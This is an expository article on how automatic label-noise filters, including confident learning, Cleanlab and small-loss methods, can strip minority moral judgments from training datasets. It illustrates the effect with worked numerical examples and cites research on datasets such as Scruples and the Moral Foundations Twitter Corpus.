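# When label cleaning removes moral dissent: noise filters and minority judgments in training data

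## Moral judgments as training labels, and why labels get cleaned

Label cleaning means searching a training dataset for labels that are probably wrong, then removing them, changing them or reducing their influence. It is used in supervised machine learning, where a model learns from examples that people have labeled, such as photographs labeled "bird" or emails labeled "spam". People make mistakes, and a model can learn them. Nobody can recheck a very large dataset by hand, so engineers use automatic filters. Many of these train a model on the data and flag the labels that the model rates as improbable.

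Moral judgments now serve as training labels too. Datasets record whether people find an action wrong, a comment hateful, or one chatbot answer better than another. An improbable label may come from a rater (a person who assigns labels to items) who misread the text or clicked the wrong button, or from one who holds an uncommon moral view and meant the label. Some uncommon moral views later became common. The question is whether cleaning removes such views along with the mistakes, and what would follow if it does.

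### Two datasets of moral judgments

The largest early collection, *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply with an abbreviation for one of five verdicts: the author is wrong, the other party is wrong, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. The collection has 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight verdicts per story. In one story, a salesperson knocks, the author says "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door before the visitor can speak, and a friend calls this rude. All seven voters sided with the author, so the label is "other", meaning the other party is wrong. None of them shared the friend's opinion, but that is only weak evidence that the opinion is rare. If one user in five held it, there would still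 be about a one in five chance that none of seven random voters did.

A second dataset records which moral concerns people see in a text. In psychology, moral foundations theory sorts these concerns into five pairs of a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) had at least three trained students read each of 35,108 tweets, on subjects such as Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy, and mark which of the ten concerns it expressed. The raters were reporting what they found in a tweet, whether or not they approved of it, and they still disagreed a good deal. Hoover and colleagues deliberately left room for this disagreement, telling raters to aim for consistency but to avoid shortcuts that would raise agreement by compromising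 their own judgment. Ten of the thirteen raters described themselves as liberal to some degree, so a minority reading among them is not necessarily a minority reading elsewhere.

Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, surveyed 45 datasets and traced the vast majority back to Scruples, ETHICS and Social-Chem-101. All three were built mainly from crowd work and posts on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young men in North America. The treatment of unusual votes in these three sources can therefore carry over into datasets with different names.

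### From several votes to one label

Most training methods expect one label per item, usually chosen by majority vote. As Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe it in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, the most common label is treated as the truth and the rest are discarded. Scruples publishes its vote counts, but it also labels each story with the verdict that got the most votes, so a story that splits eight to zero can get the same label as one that splits five to three. Hoover and colleagues used a looser rule that counts a moral concern as present if at least half the raters marked it, so two votes out of four are enough for "purity".

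With so few raters, the official label depends heavily on chance. If one person in five holds a certain view and a dataset builder draws three raters at random, at least two of them will hold that view about 10 percent of the time, and it will become the official label. With four raters and the at-least-half rule, the figure is about 18 percent. Minority judgments therefore survive as scattered single votes in a dataset that keeps every vote, and as the labels on occasional items where the minority won in a dataset of majority labels. A filter can encounter either.

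To measure what is lost by keeping only the winning verdict, Lourie and colleagues trained the same language models twice, once on that verdict and once on the share of votes for each verdict. They scored the models by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model better predicts the full spread of votes. Training on vote shares lowered it from 1.043 to 1.027 for RoBERTa and from 1.081 to 1.053 for the older BERT. These gains are small compared with the remaining gap to 0.735, their estimate of the best possible score, but they required no votes beyond those already collected.

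### What counts as noise

Label noise is the difference between the labels people gave and the labels assumed to be true. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives every item $x$ a true label $y$, which nobody observes, and a recorded label $\tilde{y}$, which may differ from it. Noise models differ in what the chance of a wrong label depends on.

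In the simplest model, uniform noise, the chance of a wrong label is the same for every example and every class. With $c$ classes and a noise rate $\tau$, the recorded label matches the true one with probability $1-\tau$ and is each of the other classes with probability $\tau/(c-1)$. If Scruples had uniform noise at a rate of 20 percent, a true "author is wrong" would turn into each of the other four verdicts 5 percent of the time, whatever the story.

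Class-dependent noise is more realistic. Here a table of probabilities $T_{ij} = p(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i)$ gives the chance that true class $i$ shows up as class $j$, so that a dog can become a cat more often than it becomes a fish. Scruples contains something close to this. A program extracted the votes by searching comments for the abbreviations, and when Lourie and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the program had caught 94 percent of the votes for "other" but only 78 percent of the requests for more information. (Strictly, those are lost votes, whereas the table describes swapped ones.)

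With item-dependent noise, the chance of error depends on the item as well as its true label, $p(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i, x)$. A blurred photograph gets more wrong labels than a sharp one, and a long story with a twist near the end probably gets more than a short one. Song and colleagues note that most methods assume the chance of error does not depend on the item, because item-dependent noise is hard to model.

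Moral disagreement, if it counts as noise at all, is item-dependent, because it is concentrated on some stories and not others. It also depends on the rater, and none of these formulas has a term for the rater. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) include one, splitting label error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. If each item has one true label for everybody, ideological leanings belong to the rater's tendencies and so count as error. A rater who thinks eating meat is wrong, and always labels accordingly, is then consistently mistaken. Chew and colleagues also give a version in which each rater may have their own true label, and there the same habit is part of the truth. The recorded labels are the same in both versions, so someone has to choose between them. Most cleaning methods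 do so implicitly by assuming one true label per item.

### Remove, flip or down-weight

Once a filter has flagged a label, there are three common things to do with it. Training normally minimizes the average loss, where the loss is a number that is high when the model finds an example's label improbable. Give each example a weight, and the quantity to minimize becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\ell(f(x_k),\tilde{y}_k),$$

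where $f(x_k)$ is the model's prediction for item $k$ and $\ell$ is the loss. Ordinary training sets every $w_k$ to 1. Removing an example sets its weight to 0, and down-weighting sets it somewhere in between. Flipping leaves the weight alone and replaces the label with another, usually the one the model prefers.

Removing, flipping and down-weighting flagged labels all shrink a minority's share if its labels are the ones flagged, but down-weighting shrinks it least. Suppose 100 votes on a yes-or-no question split 80 to 20, and the filter flags half of the 20. Removal leaves 10 dissenting votes out of 90, or 11 percent. Flipping leaves 10 out of 100, and also records ten people as holding a view they rejected. Halving the weight of the flagged votes leaves the dissenters about 16 percent of the total weight.

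### Why people clean anyway

The case for cleaning is strong. Neural networks have so many adjustable parameters that they can fit a training set with any proportion of wrong labels, and they then do badly on new data. Song and colleagues report that the standard remedies for overfitting leave a clear gap between models trained on clean labels and models trained on noisy ones. They also cite estimates that 8.0 to 38.5 percent of labels in real datasets are wrong. A developer who leaves such errors in place builds a worse product, and possibly a dangerous one if it is a medical or safety system.

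*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) defines a model as memorizing an item's noisy labels when its outputs match the proportions of those labels. If two of an item's three labels are "1", a memorizing model outputs "1" two thirds of the time. This is a failure when the item is a photograph of a dog, because one of the answers is wrong. But when the item is a moral question on which a third of people dissent, the same output accurately reflects opinion, and a developer who wants the model to represent people's views would want that output.

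Cleaning often raises test scores, but not consistently. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four collections of preference pairs, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. Each pair contains two model answers to one prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. The most reliable method used six reward models (models trained to score answers as raters would) and removed a pair if more than half of them contradicted the recorded preference. In all four collections, a chatbot trained on the remaining pairs earned a higher average score than one trained on the full data. On the collection called PKU-SafeRLHF, the score rose from 6.318 to 8.478, but reversing the recorded preferences in those pairs instead of removing them lowered it to 3.179. Of the 52 combinations of method and collection, 22 produced a higher average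 score than no cleaning.

The average score comes from another reward model, so a gain shows that cleaning moved the chatbot toward responses that model scores highly, but it cannot show that the discarded preferences were mistakes. A test set of majority labels has a similar weakness, because it gives no credit for predicting what the minority would say.

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) added a layer to BERT that learns how each rater tends to label the moral foundations tweets. The layer raised the macro F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones) on raters' individual labels from 62.6 to 72.8, which would be unlikely if the differences between raters were random. Yet when they averaged the predictions for all raters and tested the result on the aggregated labels, their model did substantially worse than ordinary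 BERT. Part of the drop is an artifact, as they acknowledge, because the average included predictions for raters who had never seen tweets of that kind. Still, anyone who looked only at the aggregated score would have picked ordinary BERT, even though it was worse at predicting individual raters' labels.

### Disagreement as information

A second line of research holds that some disagreement should stay in the data. Early language technology dealt with narrow tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, for which experts supplied the answers and a different answer was an error. Then crowdsourcing brought in many more raters, the tasks became more subjective, and disagreement grew. In "Truth Is a Lie" (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked what they called the seven myths of human annotation. In their approach, CrowdTruth, a spread of answers can represent a range of reasonable interpretations.

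Non-moral questions can also produce such a spread. When 100 raters were asked whether "technological advances generally come in waves" implies "advances in electronics come in waves", 82 said it does, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The 17 may well have reasoned that what is true of technology in general need not be true of electronics.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the subject its current name. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Human label variation, as she uses the term, covers ambiguity, uncertainty, real differences of opinion and cases with several correct answers, but not errors such as lapses of attention. She sorted existing methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or by discarding low-agreement items, and those that keep it, by training on all the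 labels. She asked dataset builders to release individual labels, and said that distinguishing errors from real variation was an open and largely neglected problem.

Three years later, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) went further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They argue that researchers first treated variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve a model's performance, and should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values, whether or not any score improves. This is a claim about values, so a developer who only wants an accurate product can reject it without making a factual error. It is easier to check their criticism that the major public preference datasets either use one rater per pair or merge several raters' judgments into a single label.

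Practice in 2026 still lags behind the argument. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that most evaluations of language models as emotion raters compare them with a single merged label. In GoEmotions, one of the two datasets studied, all raters agreed on only 13.6 percent of the texts.

Keeping every label is not a satisfactory answer either, because subjective tasks also contain careless labels, as Kraus and Kroll point out. They propose basing the decision on the task. Disagreement about the number of words in a document is error, but raters identifying sexist language have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and much of their disagreement is worth keeping. This distinction helps in choosing a policy for a whole dataset, but not in judging a particular label within a subjective one. Xu and colleagues concede that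 nobody can yet reliably separate error from variation. They report that asking raters for their reasons helps but does not fully solve the problem.

An automatic filter usually has no record of why raters chose their labels. Suppose forty raters blame the author of a story and two do not. One of the two mixed up the people in the story, while the other understood it and thinks the author was entitled to act that way. Both gave the same label to the same text, so a model that reads only the text assigns both labels the same probability and the same loss. Confident learning, which compares such probabilities with a threshold for each class, will therefore keep both labels or flag both, and so will a filter that uses the loss. Both methods rely on how unusual the label is.

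## How confident learning decides that a label is wrong

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find wrong labels without a list of the right ones. The method uses the recorded labels and a model's predicted probability of each class for each item. It uses no information about the raters. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) counts it among the most prominent methods of its kind, and Cleanlab, a free software library, implements it.

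### Predictions for labels the model has not seen

The probabilities must come from a model that did not train on the label being checked, because a model can memorize a wrong label and then predict it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on human-labeled photographs, about 40 percent of them mislabeled, until the classifiers reproduced at least 99 percent of the wrong labels. Searching for labels that disagreed with the classifier's prediction then caught at most 1 percent of the errors.

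Cross-validation avoids this problem. An engineer splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and records its predictions for the fourth. After four rounds, with a different part held out each time, every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on its label. Northcutt and colleagues use four parts, and Cleanlab's built-in routine uses five.

Let $\hat{p}_j(x)$ be the probability that such a model assigns to class $j$ for item $x$. An example's self-confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the example's existing label. Other filters use the loss, which is high when self-confidence is low. In a moral dataset, self-confidence roughly measures how often other raters gave the same label to similar acts.

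### A threshold for each class

The simplest filter flags a label whenever it differs from the model's top answer. Northcutt and colleagues use this filter as a baseline but note that models are often more confident about some classes than others, particularly when one class is much larger. The top answer then favors the class with the inflated probabilities.

Their remedy is to give each class its own threshold, the average self-confidence of the examples that carry its label:

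$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k:\,\tilde{y}_k=j}\hat{p}_j(x_k),$$

where $\tilde{y}_k$ is the recorded label of example $k$ and $n_j$ is the number of examples labeled $j$. If a model gives high probabilities to everything labeled "wrong", the threshold for "wrong" rises with them. The lecture notes in MIT CSAIL's *Label Errors and Confident Learning* trace the idea to work by Elkan and Noto (2008) on data in which only some of the positive examples have labels.

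The method then guesses a true class for each item. It looks for classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and if there are several, it picks the most probable:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \underset{j:\,\hat{p}_j(x)\ge t_j}{\arg\max}\ \hat{p}_j(x).$$

If no class reaches its threshold, the method makes no guess and leaves the example out of its counts. Northcutt and colleagues present this as a defense against items that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a chair among the animals. On moral questions, it also tends to leave out items that split opinion, because they too can fall short of every threshold.

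### From counts to removals

The guesses go into a table called the confident joint, where entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of examples labeled $i$ that the method guesses are class $j$. In MIT CSAIL's illustration, the method guesses "dog" for 100 images labeled "dog", 56 labeled "fox" and 32 labeled "cow". The last two groups are suspected label errors.

Because the table omits examples without a guess, the next step scales it up to the full dataset. With $n$ examples in all, the estimated share that carry label $i$ and truly belong to class $j$ is

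$$\hat{Q}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{l} C_{il}}\cdot\frac{n_i}{n}.$$

This assumes that the uncounted examples with a given label contain errors at the same rate as the counted ones.

Northcutt and colleagues offer several ways to choose which examples to remove. Their default removes the examples in the off-diagonal cells of the confident joint, where the label and the guess differ. Pruning by class uses the scaled-up estimate instead. From each class $i$, it removes the $n\sum_{j\ne i}\hat{Q}_{ij}$ examples with the lowest self-confidence. For each pair of different classes $i$ and $j$, pruning by noise rate removes $n\hat{Q}_{ij}$ examples labeled $i$, starting with those where $\hat{p}_j(x)-\hat{p}_i(x)$ is largest. A stricter variant removes only the examples that both kinds of pruning would remove.

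The final model then trains on the remaining examples, with more weight on classes that lost many examples. Each example of class $i$ gets the weight $\hat{Q}_{y=i}/\hat{Q}_{ii}$, the estimated true size of the class divided by the estimated size of its correctly labeled part.

Confident learning performs well on the kind of mistakes it was designed for. Northcutt and colleagues corrupted 40 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at random according to a fixed table of class-to-class error rates. A network trained on the corrupted data classified 60.2 percent of test images correctly, compared with 86.7 percent for one trained after cleaning. In a test with 20 percent corruption, the default rule found 86 percent of the wrong labels, though a third of the labels it flagged were correct. Li and colleagues found that confident learning performed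 about as well as their own newer method, which raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points across 22 noisy image settings.

Results on naturally occurring labels are less clear-cut. When Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 58 percent had a wrong label, a second valid label or a class that overlapped with another, and the rest had none of these problems. In a collection of Amazon reviews, the method flagged a one-star rating attached to the comment "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The customer meant the rating, but the simple word-based model had not detected the sarcasm.

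### An example with 900 judgments

Suppose a dataset contains 900 judgments. Each is one rater's label for one act, either "acceptable" or "wrong". Of these judgments, 400 are about plainly kind acts, 400 are about plainly cruel acts and 100 are about a single disputed practice. On the kind and cruel acts, 10 percent of the labels go against the majority. On the disputed practice, four of the 100 raters answer "acceptable". The model's probabilities match these shares.

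| | Labeled "acceptable" | Labeled "wrong" | Model's probability of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind acts | 360 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Cruel acts | 40 | 360 | 0.90 |
| Disputed practice | 4 | 96 | 0.96 |

The threshold for "wrong" is the average probability of "wrong" over the 496 judgments with that label:

$$t_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{40(0.10)+360(0.90)+96(0.96)}{496} \approx 0.847.$$

The same calculation for "acceptable" gives about 0.812. The disputed practice has a probability of 0.96 for "wrong", which is above 0.847, so the method estimates that its true label is "wrong" and flags all four dissenting labels. It also flags the 40 "wrong" labels on kind acts and the 40 "acceptable" labels on cruel acts, for a total of 84.

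Pruning by class and pruning by noise rate select the same 84 labels, and both rank the four dissenters first for removal. The dissenters have a self-confidence of 0.04, the lowest in the data, compared with 0.10 for the other 80. A cautious engineer who deleted only the four most suspicious labels would therefore delete these four.

After cleaning, the disputed practice has 96 labels, all "wrong", so everyone seems to agree about it. Reweighting makes this apparent agreement stronger. The method estimates that 500 judgments truly belong to the class "wrong", of which 456 remain, so each gets a weight of about 1.10. The 96 majority labels on the disputed practice then count as about 105, more than the number of people who judged it.

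The calculation is the same whether the four raters clicked the wrong button or meant their answers.

### Larger minorities and cleaner data

If the disputed practice instead splits 60 to 40 and everything else stays the same, the thresholds fall to about 0.791 for "wrong" and 0.782 for "acceptable". The model gives the practice probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, both below their thresholds, so the method makes no guess. The paper's default rule then flags none of the labels on the practice, and all 40 dissenting labels stay in the data.

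The change between these outcomes is abrupt. Let $x$ be the share of raters who call the practice wrong. The default rule flags the dissenters when $x$ reaches the threshold, which itself depends on $x$:

$$x \ \ge\ \frac{328+100x^2}{400+100x}.$$

The 328 is the sum of the self-confidences of the 400 "wrong" labels on kind and cruel acts. When we multiply out the inequality, the $100x^2$ terms cancel, leaving $x \ge 0.82$. The minority therefore loses all its labels if it has 18 raters but keeps them all if it has 19.

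This cutoff depends on how much raters agree about everything else. If 99 percent of the other 800 judgments match the majority, instead of 90 percent, the cutoff for "wrong" rises to about 0.976. The disputed practice, at 0.96, now falls below it, so the default rule keeps the four dissenting labels. In general, if a share $a$ of the labels on kind and cruel acts agrees with the majority, the cutoff is roughly $a^2+(1-a)^2$.

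| Agreement on the other 800 judgments | Majority share at which dissent is flagged | Largest minority, out of 100, that loses all its labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 32 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 18 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.9802 | 1 |

Careless labels on easy cases make the filter more likely to remove dissenting labels on hard ones. They lower the average self-confidence, and with it the threshold, so the method makes confident guesses about questions on which people really differ. A dataset builder who pays for more careful labeling of the easy cases protects minority judgments on the hard ones, even without changing the filter.

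The simple rule that compares each label with the model's top answer has no such protection and removes any minority, whatever its size. It flags the four dissenters whether agreement elsewhere is 90 or 99 percent, and it flags all 40 when labels for the practice split 60 to 40.

These results also assume that the model's probabilities reflect the right degree of uncertainty. Northcutt and colleagues note that neural networks are often overconfident, and the class thresholds correct for this only when it affects a whole class in the same way. Suppose the labels for the practice split 60 to 40, but an overconfident model assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.90 for the practice and assigns the majority answer 0.99 for every kind or cruel act. The threshold for "wrong" is then about 0.893. The practice's 0.90 is just above that, so the method flags all 40 dissenting labels.

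### What the current library does

Cleanlab's default rule differs from the one Northcutt and colleagues recommend in the paper. The library's main function prunes by noise rate unless the user chooses otherwise. The recommended rule is available as an option, and in a source code comment, a developer asks whether to make it the default. Version 2.9.0 of the library came out in January 2026, according to the *cleanlab* page on piwheels, a package index.

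Both rules flag the four dissenters in the original example and spare them in the 99 percent version, but they differ on the 60/40 split. Pruning by noise rate relies on the scaled-up estimate, which assumes that the uncounted judgments contain errors at the same rate as the counted ones. One in ten of the counted "acceptable" labels looked wrong, so the library estimates that 44 of the 440 "acceptable" labels are errors. Only 40 of those 440 labels are on cruel acts, so it flags four more on the disputed practice, where the "acceptable" labels look next most suspicious.

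The estimate also puts the number of errors among the 460 "wrong" labels at 46. Forty of these are on kind acts, so the other six come from the majority's labels on the disputed practice. If these six and the four flagged dissenting labels were all removed, each side would lose a tenth of its labels and the split would stay at 60 to 40. But Cleanlab's last step removes the flag from any label that matches the model's top answer. This clears the six majority labels and leaves the four dissenting ones flagged, so the minority's share falls from 40 percent to 37.5 when the flagged labels are removed.

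That is a small loss, and there are good reasons for both features. Cleanlab's documentation warns that the unscaled count can underestimate errors in data with few classes, and suggests the scaled count when there are fewer than four. Withdrawing flags from labels that the model rates most likely presumably prevents many false alarms. But on questions with two answers, the combination always disadvantages the less common one.

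Users can also ask for only a fraction of the suspected errors, although the documentation recommends against it. With the setting at one tenth, the library would remove eight labels from the original example: four of the 40 "wrong" labels on kind acts and all four dissenting labels on the disputed practice. Another setting guarantees that each class keeps a minimum number of examples. This protects rare classes, but "acceptable" is rare in this example only among the labels on the disputed practice.

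### When the theorems apply

Northcutt and colleagues prove that when four conditions hold, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, and estimates the error rates correctly, apart from rounding.

Confident learning assumes that each item has one true label. ImageNet violates this assumption because it accidentally includes the class "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, twice. The method flagged 417 images in one of the two classes as belonging in the other. Inspecting the images could not confirm this, since the two classes mean the same thing. A moral question on which reasonable people can differ may be more like this case than like a photo of a dog with the wrong label.

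Confident learning requires class-dependent noise, meaning that the chance $T_{ij}$ of an item of true class $i$ getting label $j$ is the same for every item in that class. Northcutt and colleagues defend this assumption as reasonable for many datasets.

The first theorem, which assumes perfect probabilities, also requires each correct entry of this table, $T_{jj}$, to be larger than both $T_{jk}$ and $T_{kj}$ for every other class $k$. The second theorem, which is more realistic, requires only $T_{jj} > T_{kj}$. This means the label "wrong" must be more common on acts that are truly wrong than on acts that are truly acceptable.

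Finally, the model's probabilities must be close enough to the ideal ones, which are the rates in $T$. The second theorem allows an error in every probability, provided that no error moves a probability across its threshold and no item reaches two thresholds at once. Northcutt and colleagues give the example of a dog mislabeled "fox". If the ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the model can underestimate that probability by nearly 0.1 and the method will still identify the item as a dog.

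Under the weaker form of the dominance condition, confident learning can overrule a majority. Suppose there are only the 400 kind and 400 cruel acts, and raters are so tolerant of cruelty that 240 of the 400 labels on cruel acts are "acceptable". On kind acts, 40 of the 400 labels are still "wrong". The threshold for "wrong" drops to 0.34, because even on cruel acts the model gives that label a probability of only 0.40. The threshold for "acceptable" is 0.78, and cruel acts fall short of it with a probability of 0.60. Since they meet only the threshold for "wrong", the method guesses "wrong" for all of them and flags the 240 majority labels as errors.

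It can do this because the raters' tolerance is even across a whole class, so the label "wrong" still indicates cruelty even though it is in the minority. Cleanlab would not reproduce the result, because its last step would remove all 240 flags on the grounds that "acceptable" is the model's top prediction for those acts.

### A society that is wrong about one practice

Confident learning assumes that label noise depends only on an example's true class. Moral error usually breaks this assumption because it is concentrated on particular acts. A society can judge most acts correctly and still make a serious mistake about one.

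If the four dissenters in the original 900 judgments are right, the disputed practice is acceptable and the 96 people out of 100 who condemn it are mistaken. The class of acceptable acts then includes both the kind acts and the disputed practice. Raters mislabel the kind acts 10 percent of the time and the practice 96 percent of the time, so the class has no single error rate.

Checking the other conditions would not reveal the problem. Averaged over the class, raters call acceptable acts wrong 27.2 percent of the time and cruel acts acceptable 10 percent of the time, so the correct entries are still much larger than the incorrect ones. The condition on the model's probabilities also fails, and better modeling cannot fix it. The ideal probability of "acceptable" for the disputed practice, based on the class average, is 0.728, but a model that accurately predicts what raters say gives it 0.04.

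There are now 176 wrong labels: 40 on kind acts, 40 on cruel acts and 96 on the disputed practice. Confident learning flags the same 84 labels as before, and 80 of them are wrong, so its precision is 95 percent. But it deletes all the correct labels on the practice and keeps all 96 wrong ones. It estimates an overall error rate of 9.3 percent, when the actual rate is 19.6 percent.

If instead the majority is right about the practice, all 84 flags are correct and the method has found every error in the dataset. The second condition still fails, since raters mislabel cruel acts 10 percent of the time and the practice only 4 percent, but the theorems give sufficient conditions, and the method often works when they aren't met. The labels and probabilities are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can distinguish the two. That requires other information, such as the raters' reasons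 or an independent argument about the practice.

The second condition often fails on ordinary data as well. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested it on Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes with labels of uneven quality. If errors depended only on the true class, they would be random within each class, and no model could predict them from the picture. The researchers estimated that a network would then have to disagree with at least 38 percent of the recorded labels it was not trained on. Their network disagreed with only 16 percent, because it had learned which pictures tend to get which wrong labels and repeated those errors on new pictures.

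*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) ran a similar test on CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs in 100 classes with labels from human raters. The test rejected the assumption for the dataset as a whole, but the errors in about 50 of the classes were compatible with it.

The closest real case to the society in the example comes from document sorting. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, in 16 categories such as "letter" and "memo". Seven volunteers checked every page over about two years and found that 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong. The original collection had no written definitions of its categories, and many errors followed a pattern. For instance, 84 percent of the 3,878 pages that the reviewers moved out of "letter" were memos.

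Larson and Leach then ran Cleanlab 2.9.0 with its default settings on the 40,000 test pages, using probabilities from eleven different models. Depending on the model, Cleanlab found between 10.5 and 22.8 percent of the labels that the reviewers had judged wrong or could not settle, and between 40 and 57 percent of its flags were correct. It found the smallest share of these labels when it used the most accurate model, because that model had learned the faulty conventions best. The reviewers could write definitions and check each page against them, but people may disagree about the definitions too when the labels concern a disputed moral practice.

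Some pages in the dataset contain only a notice that an image is not available online, and most of them are labeled "advertisement". The test set has 54 such pages, 11 of them with some other label. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. A filter that relies on those predictions would flag the 11 exceptions and accept the 43 pages labeled "advertisement", although the reviewers concluded that none of the 54 belonged in any category.

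## How loss-based filters decide that a label is wrong

Confident learning checks each label against a model that did not train on it. Loss-based filters instead train a network on every label, right or wrong, and track which ones it learns first. The filtering can happen during training, so it needs no cross-validation.

The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a single label is the negative natural logarithm of its self-confidence:

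$$\ell = -\ln \hat{p}_{\tilde{y}}(x).$$

A label that the model gives a probability of 0.96 has a loss of 0.04, and one that it gives a probability of 0.04 has a loss of 3.2. Ranking labels by loss therefore reverses their ranking by self-confidence. In the example with 900 judgments, the four dissenting labels on the disputed practice have a loss of 3.2, and the 80 careless labels on kind and cruel acts have a loss of 2.3.

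### Common patterns first

A large network can eventually reach a low loss on every label in a photograph collection, but it takes longer to do so on the wrong ones. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with 50 percent label noise. Its accuracy on validation images peaked at 84.8 percent, then fell to 55.9 percent by the end of training, when it had memorized many of the wrong labels.

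The usual explanation comes from Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network 100 times, each time from a new random starting point and for one pass through the data. On real images, the network got many of the same examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with random static, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and only later memorize examples that don't fit.

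Uncommon moral judgments and wrong clicks are both exceptions to a pattern. If each story in a dataset is labeled by majority vote, and annotators with the minority view happened to win the vote on a few stories, those labels will contradict the labels on similar stories. Their loss will be high at first and fall later, as the network memorizes details of those texts.

In a dataset that keeps individual votes, the loss of a dissenting label may never fall. The same text appears with conflicting labels, so a network minimizes its average loss by giving each label a probability equal to its share of the votes. If four raters in 100 call a practice acceptable, a network that has fitted the data perfectly gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.04. Each of those four labels then has a loss of 3.2, and further training won't lower it.

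### The small-loss rule and co-teaching

The small-loss rule treats low-loss examples as correctly labeled and trains on those. Its best-known form is the method that Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, introduced. Two networks with different random starting points see the same small batch of examples. Each picks out the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on that selection. The share of the batch that each network keeps in epoch $T$ (an epoch is one pass through the data) is

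$$R(T) = 1 - \tau\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{T}{10},\,1\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the noise rate, which the method assumes the engineer knows or can estimate. With a noise rate of 20 percent, the share dropped grows by two percentage points per epoch until it reaches 20 percent. The filter tightens gradually because the networks start to memorize wrong labels as training goes on.

The exchange is meant to keep errors from building up. A network that trains on its own selections grows more confident in the mistaken ones, whereas a second network may correct them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with half of the labels randomly altered, Han and colleagues raised test accuracy from 66.1 to 91.3 percent. But two networks that train on the same text and the same raters' labels will probably both assign a dissenting label a low probability, in which case the exchange does not keep it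 from being filtered out.

How much dissent the small-loss rule removes depends on the noise rate that the engineer enters. Take the version of the 900 judgments in which the disputed practice splits 60 to 40. The careless labels on other acts have a loss of 2.3, the 40 dissenting labels 0.92, and the 60 majority labels on the practice 0.51. If a filter ranks all 900 at once, it removes the following:

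| Noise rate entered | Careless labels removed | Dissenting labels removed | Majority labels on the practice removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 13.3% | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 60 |

All the dissent survives if an engineer counts only the careless labels as noise and enters the first figure as the noise rate, but judgments of the practice appear unanimous if the engineer counts every departure from the majority and enters the second. At 20 percent, the practice disappears from the training data altogether. Confident learning's default rule, which has no noise rate to set, kept all 100 of these labels.

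The first round of removal also affects later ones. Once the network stops training on the 40 dissenting labels, the only labels left for that practice are "wrong", and the network's probability for "acceptable" drops toward zero. The loss on the dissenting labels then rises, which makes them less likely to be selected for training later. Co-teaching leaves the dataset intact, but the finished model has learned little from the labels that were repeatedly skipped.

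### Splitting the losses into two groups

Arazo and colleagues avoid the need for a known noise rate. After each epoch they plot the losses of all the examples, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and fit two overlapping curves to them, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels. The curves are beta distributions, which suit the data better than bell curves because the losses of correct labels bunch up near zero. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a label with loss $\ell$ is wrong:

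$$w = \frac{\lambda_1\,p(\ell\mid \text{wrong})}{\lambda_0\,p(\ell\mid \text{correct})+\lambda_1\,p(\ell\mid \text{wrong})},$$

where $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are the estimated shares of correct and wrong labels.

No example is thrown away. The network trains on a blend of the recorded label and its own guess $z$:

$$(1-w)\,\tilde{y} + w\,z.$$

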